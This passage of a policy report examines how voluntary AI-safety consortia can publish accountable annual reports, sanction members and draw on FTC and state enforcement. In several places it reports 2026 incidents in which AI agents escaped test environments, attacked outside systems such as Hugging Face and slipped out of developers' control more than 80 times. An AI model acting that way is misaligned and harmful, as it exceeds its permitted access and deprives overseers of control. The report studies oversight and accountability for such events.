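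Totals are harder to keep anonymous when a consortium has only six members. If it reported that its members had shared 40 flaws, then restated the figure as 31 after one member left, anyone could work out that the former member had shared nine. The consortium could avoid this by not revising old totals and by giving small numbers as ranges, such as "fewer than five".

A total can also hide a member that contributes nothing. Sixty flaws might mean that six members shared ten each, or that one shared 55, another shared five and the other four shared none. The consortium could report how many members had shared any flaws and roughly what proportion of the total came from the most active one.

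A trusted outsider can read the full record and report publicly on whether the published version is accurate. METR's private and public reports on the Hugging Face attack worked partly this way, and the Global Network Initiative's assessors see company files that the public does not. The outsider would need to check only a random sample of entries. If 10 per cent of the entries in a 300-entry log were wrong, a random sample of 30 would contain at least one error about 96 per cent of the time. If only 2 per cent were wrong, it would contain one less than half the time.

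Sampling the log cannot reveal a flaw that a member never entered, so the outsider should also check whether flaws recorded elsewhere, such as in the company's internal list of repairs, appear in the log. The outsider should be free to report that a company refused to share that list.

### A one-page annual report

A consortium of six developers could fit the most useful information on one page. The figures below are invented.

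| Item | Example entry | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Promises kept | Members tested 13 of 14 new models before release. Developer E tested one model nine days late. | Which company has to explain itself |
| Warnings shared | Five of six members shared 46 flaws. The most active member supplied between a quarter and a half. | Whether someone is taking warnings without giving any |
| Severity | Fewer than 5 were critical and 12 were high. | How serious the problems were |
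| Repairs | Members repaired 39 of the 46 within 30 days. Two were still open after 90 days. | Whether members act on warnings |
| Results | The same set of attacks succeeded 6 per cent of the time against the median member's models and 15 per cent against the worst. Last year's figures were 9 and 31 per cent. | Whether the models are getting harder to misuse |
| Outside check | An assessor compared 30 entries with company records and found one wrong date. One member refused interviews. | How far to trust the other rows |
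| Withheld | Details of seven flaws, until repair or 1 December next year at the latest | What is still secret and for how long |
| Activity and cost | 11 meetings; $3 million, including staff time | What the work cost |

A real report would print Developer E's name. It would not name the member with the worst result, but each company could tell from its own score whether it was that member. The chief executive of the lowest-scoring company might find that uncomfortable even if no customer found out.

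A consortium could adapt the scale in the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* for the severity row, but biological risks would need a different scale.

The results row needs the most care. To stop members from training their models to pass, the outside assessor could keep the list of attacks secret, replace a fifth of it each year and publish the retired attacks once they were harmless. It would calculate the yearly change in results using only the attacks that appeared in both years.

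The repairs row does reveal that two old flaws still work against somebody's model. A determined attacker probably assumes that already, and the entry doesn't identify the model or the method. If the assessor thought this was too risky to publish in a particular year, the consortium could report the open flaws together with the withheld ones.

If a member refused to supply its figures, the consortium could still publish the page with a note that five of the six members had taken part. Customers could then ask each company whether it was one of the five.

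## What happens when a member falls short

Suppose a consortium's annual report names Developer E for testing a model nine days late, and Developer E replies only that its staff were busy. Nobody in the consortium can fine the company or take its model off the market, but other members and people outside the group can still make the company face consequences for the late test.

### Seven consequences that need no formal authority

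| Consequence | Who can start it | What it costs the member | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private pressure | Any member that learns of the failure | An awkward conversation between executives | The critic has broken the same promise, or wants a favour |
| Loss of shared information | The other members, if their agreement allows it | Later warning of new attacks | The member supplies more warnings than it receives |
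| Expulsion | The other members, if the charter allows it | The benefits of membership, and some reputation | The member was ready to leave anyway |
| Published criticism | Anyone with evidence | Reputation, and sometimes a legal inquiry | Outsiders cannot check the facts, or lose interest |
| An evaluator's withdrawal | The evaluator | An outside endorsement | A more lenient evaluator takes the work |
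| Buyers' and insurers' terms | Large customers and insurers | Lost sales or higher premiums | No rival is safer, or the developer can do without insurance |
| Staff protest | Employees | Skilled people, and embarrassing publicity | Staff fear dismissal, or own shares that would lose value |

Cutting off shared information can hurt the wrong people. If the other four developers stop telling Developer E about new jailbreaks, attackers may use those jailbreaks against its customers. The group could withhold research and advice but keep passing on urgent warnings, though Developer E would then lose much less.

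Published criticism has more force when breaking the commitment is also illegal. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this. California's SB 53 requires major developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and bars misleading statements about whether they do (Fortune, 2026). The group could therefore accuse OpenAI of breaking the law as well as its own commitments.

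An evaluator's withdrawal may soon matter more. If an auditor hired under the White House Accord resigned in January and explained why, the company would have to find a replacement with officials and customers watching.

Buyers can write a safety promise into a contract. A hospital group that spends $30 million a year with Developer E could reserve the right to cancel if the company releases an untested model. Insurers could charge more for the same failure, but they have seen too few losses from frontier AI to have much basis for a price. They can also refuse to cover the risk, and in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer that has excluded AI losses has no financial reason to check how carefully a developer tests.

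Employees can draw attention to problems that outsiders cannot see. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), an AP report, noted that lawmakers seemed to be responding partly to his concerns.

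Staff do not always push towards caution, though. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees, many of whom owned equity in it, threatened to leave. He was back within days, and the staff had defeated the board responsible for overseeing him.

### How a voluntary promise can acquire legal force

A company that was free to make no promise can still break the law by making one and not keeping it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC (1983) set out what it must show in a deception case:

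1. There was a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead consumers. The FTC doesn't have to prove that it actually misled anyone.
2. The consumers in question were acting reasonably. If a company aimed its claim at a particular group, such as hospital managers, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
3. The claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought or how they used it. The FTC presumes this for express claims and for claims that significantly involve safety.

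If Developer E promised customers on its website that "we test every model for biological risks before release", the FTC would have a fairly strong case. The promise is specific, it concerns safety, and the test records would show that it was false. If Developer E had said only that "safety is at the heart of everything we do", it could call this puffery, an exaggeration that ordinary people do not take seriously.

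Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* (2023) applied this reasoning to the promises that companies made to the Biden White House. The law firm argued that the FTC could enforce at least the more definite ones, such as the promise to test models for listed risks. It pointed to numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two voluntary schemes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. The FTC also considers the overall impression a statement makes on a consumer, so a carefully placed qualification does not always protect a company.

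Those precedents are strongest where the facts are simple. Many of the data-transfer cases depended on whether a company had a current certification, which an official could look up. It is much harder to prove whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

Other lawyers doubt that AI companies' public statements give the FTC much basis for enforcement. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy on companies that secretly steer their models' answers. *Comments FTC AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), written for the think tank TechFreedom in response, argues that AI services' claims about accuracy and fairness cannot support a deception case. The International Center for Law & Economics examined the major providers' statements and also thought that the FTC might lack a viable basis for enforcing the policy. Both were writing about accuracy and bias. Their argument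 applies well to vague safety claims, but less well to a promise with a date and a checkable result.

The FTC could also argue that a practice was unfair, which does not require a broken promise. It would have to show that the practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh it. This argument might suit a case in which an escaped agent harmed people who had never used the developer's products.

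### Why the first penalty is often only an order

The FTC can compel a company to answer questions before proving any wrongdoing. It can send a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena that requires documents, testimony or written answers, and ask a court to enforce it. Other consortium members can ask Developer E the same questions but cannot make it reply.

If the FTC decides to act, the company often settles without admitting liability. The FTC normally takes public comment on a settlement for 30 days before deciding whether to make the order final (FTC, 2025). The order typically requires the company to stop the deception, and may also require audits or other safeguards.

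Fines usually come later. The law firm Mintz (2026) put the civil penalty at $53,088 for each violation of a final order. The FTC can also seek penalties when a company knowingly breaks one of its formal rules, or engages in conduct it knew the agency had already condemned in a written decision. Such a decision in a litigated case against one developer could therefore put any others that did the same thing at risk.

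The Supreme Court made compensation harder to get in 2021, when it ruled unanimously that the FTC could not obtain money under the provision that lets it go straight to court for an injunction, according to an interview on JD Supra. To obtain money for a deceptive practice that breaks no specific rule, the agency generally has to win an administrative case first and then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

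If Developer E were already under an order and a court counted each day of its nine-day delay as a violation, the maximum penalty would be about $478,000. That is less than a twentieth of the weekly revenue of a model that earns $10 million a week. But penalties can be much larger when a violation affects many people. In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about privacy. It paid no fine but agreed to an order that required independent audits every two years. In 2019, it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken that order.

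Section 5 has a more basic weakness as a way of enforcing safety promises. Deception law requires a company's words to match its conduct, so Developer E could comply by deleting the promise instead of testing earlier. The threat of a lawsuit also gives every developer's lawyers a reason to change "we will" to "we aim to".

### Is the White House Accord definite enough?

Much of the Accord's September text would be difficult to enforce. The December deadlines made some of its promises more precise:

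| Promise | Could the FTC show that a company broke it? |
|---|---|
| A belief that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely | Probably not, unless the company did not really hold that belief |
| "Robust" internal controls | Only in an extreme case, such as a company that monitored almost nothing |
| An external auditor by 31 December 2026 | Yes, if the company hired nobody |
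| Minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Yes, if there were none, but probably not if they were merely weak |
| A board committee that the company "will aim to" convene by 31 January 2027 | Only if the company never seriously tried |

The FTC would also have to connect the promise to consumers. In a passage quoted by The Western Journal, the signatories say that companies should develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". The Western Journal also reproduced a post in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the commitments should give people more confidence in the technology. These statements would make it harder for a company to argue afterwards that nobody was supposed to rely on the commitments.

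A company could point out in its defence that House Speaker Mike Johnson called the commitments voluntary, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). That would not be a complete answer, since companies also joined Privacy Shield voluntarily. A better defence might be that the White House, not the company, announced the deadlines. The FTC's case would be much stronger against a signatory that repeated the deadlines on its own website or in its sales material.

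### What followed the 2026 incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. The main responses came from these sources:

| Source | Response | What it could compel |
|---|---|---|
| The companies | They paused some testing and releases, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and published its findings | Changes inside the company that made them |
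| A consortium | No public sanction | Nothing, as far as outsiders can tell |
| An evaluator | METR reported on the Hugging Face attack | Nothing, but it gave others facts to use |
| The state | The FTC and a Senate subcommittee opened inquiries, 15 states demanded information, and California sued OpenAI | Documents and testimony, and changes in conduct if California wins |
| The press | The New York Post revealed the FTC inquiry and Axios the subpoenas | Nothing, but the public learned of them |

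Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* (2026) reported that Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days before California filed its case.

The companies acted first, and probably had to, since nobody else could have shut down a training run that evening. But each company chose how long to pause and what to publish. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, mentioned that OpenAI delayed a new model at the end of September. The delay was a real sacrifice, but no outsider decided when it should end.

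The FTC opened its investigation in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September. Two weeks later it sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported. Each demand was more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

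The FTC asked for marketing material and privacy policies as well as records of safety incidents, perhaps to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. Ferguson, its chairman, suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* noted that he also sits on the White House's AI task force, so he works with an administration that prefers the industry to police itself. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of a violation.

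On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent Altman a letter. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reported that Hawley asked 16 detailed questions and called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour. He wanted answers and documents by 1 October. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. OpenAI replied that it had already investigated the incident extensively and published a detailed report.

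Hawley relied partly on METR's report, a good example of what Bovens calls diagonal accountability. METR could not compel OpenAI to explain its decisions, but a Senate committee can issue subpoenas. Hawley also went further than the report. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that METR had not determined when OpenAI learned of the agents' unauthorised behaviour, which matters a great deal to the charge of recklessness. Hawley complained that the evaluators had been unable to query the internal model responsible for 95 per cent of the agents' attack activity. He therefore used his official investigation to ask about the gaps in METR's voluntary one.

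California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing, which would violate the state's Unfair Competition Law. He is using state law to do roughly what the FTC could do under section 5. Bonta also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it threatens a considerable number of people. That claim could succeed even if OpenAI had never promised anything.

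Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint mentions more than 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, each of the two named defendants would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI.

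A court could count differently, as California courts did in a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants. They counted each misleading communication separately, and in 2022 an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson. The court order could still matter more to OpenAI than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reported that the suit would force the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

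No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The figure of 80 also came from OpenAI's own report to the attorney general's office. If the companies that count their failures most carefully attract the most lawsuits, others will learn to keep poorer records. A state can reduce this risk by requiring every developer to report the same kinds of incident and by treating concealment more harshly than disclosure.

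### Did any consortium punish a member?

There is no public sign that the FMF, the NIST consortium or any other voluntary group penalised OpenAI or Anthropic over these incidents. Members of a NIST task group commented on the government's new guidance for handling escaped agents, but their comments were help with future incidents and did not judge past ones.

This silence is stronger evidence against some penalties than others. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a consortium privately reprimanded a member, and that outsiders would hear about only one reprimand in five. If the observer hears nothing, the chance falls only to about 44 per cent. An expulsion would be much harder to hide, because the FMF publishes a list of its members. If outsiders would learn of 95 per cent of expulsions, hearing nothing would lower a 50 per cent chance of expulsion to about 5 per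 cent.

We can therefore reasonably conclude that the FMF expelled nobody, but its members may have criticized each other privately, as INPO does with plants. There are stronger reasons to doubt that the FMF applied much pressure. It has published no procedure for judging a member, and two of the six members that might have judged the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic, had each caused one.

A private reprimand would also do little for anyone outside the group. A customer cannot find out whether OpenAI faced any consequences from its peers.

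### The trouble with harsh and mild penalties

A voluntary group cannot impose a penalty that costs a member more than leaving would. Suppose membership is worth $15 million a year to Developer E, and it can gain $20 million by releasing a model before testing it. If the group charges it $5 million, it will pay and still come out $15 million ahead. If the group charges it $25 million, it will leave, lose the $15 million from membership and still come out $5 million ahead. No penalty the group sets would stop it from releasing the model early.

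Mild rules risk letting members do too little, as in Responsible Care, where chemical companies could stay in the programme without doing much about their pollution. Harsh rules can drive members out. They are also hard to apply to small failures: if expulsion is the only penalty, the other members will hesitate to expel Developer E over a nine-day delay, and Developer E will know that.

Some scholars recommend penalties that rise in steps. Elinor Ostrom studied farmers, fishers and herders who shared natural resources. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes how the groups that lasted usually punished a first offence lightly and repeat offences more severely. A light first penalty keeps a member who made an honest mistake, and it shows everyone that somebody is watching. But this approach may work less well in a voluntary consortium, because a developer can leave one much more easily than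 a farmer can move a field to another irrigation system.

For small, repeated breaches, steps can work even if membership is worth only $15 million. Suppose Developer E saves $2 million each time it tests late. A penalty of $1 million for the first breach, $3 million for the second and $8 million for the third would leave it better off only the first time. The five developers might agree on steps like these:

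1. A member that tests late explains why to the others, in writing and within two weeks.
2. If the explanation is poor or the member is late again, the group names it in the annual report.
3. After a third breach, the member loses its vote and its access to shared research, but still receives urgent warnings.
4. After a fourth, the group expels it and publishes the reasons.

The group should be able to skip steps if a member hides a breach or releases a model that it knows to be dangerous. Even immediate expulsion would not deter the breach that gains a member $20 million, because expulsion costs only $15 million. The group would have to make leaving more expensive. If the hospital group bought only from members, Developer E would also lose a $30 million contract by leaving. Leaving would then cost $45 million, so a $25 million penalty could deter the breach. The operators' insurer gives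 INPO similar leverage by requiring membership, but an AI consortium would have to check that such a condition did not break antitrust law.

A consortium can also leave the final penalty to the state. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that persuasion works best when a regulator has a severe penalty in reserve. US advertisers already pair a voluntary body with a regulator in this way. The National Advertising Division, an industry body founded in 1971, examines claims in advertisements, often after a competitor complains. It can only recommend that a company change or drop a claim, but if the company refuses to take part or ignores the recommendation, the division can refer the case to the FTC. The division reports that advertisers follow the great majority of its recommendations.

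The five developers could write a similar referral into their charter. Members would probably share less with one another if a rival could pass the information to a regulator, so the group would have to limit referrals to broken promises and exclude warnings that members volunteer. The FTC could also ignore a referral. But Developer E could no longer avoid every consequence by resigning, because its promise to customers would remain on record after it left.
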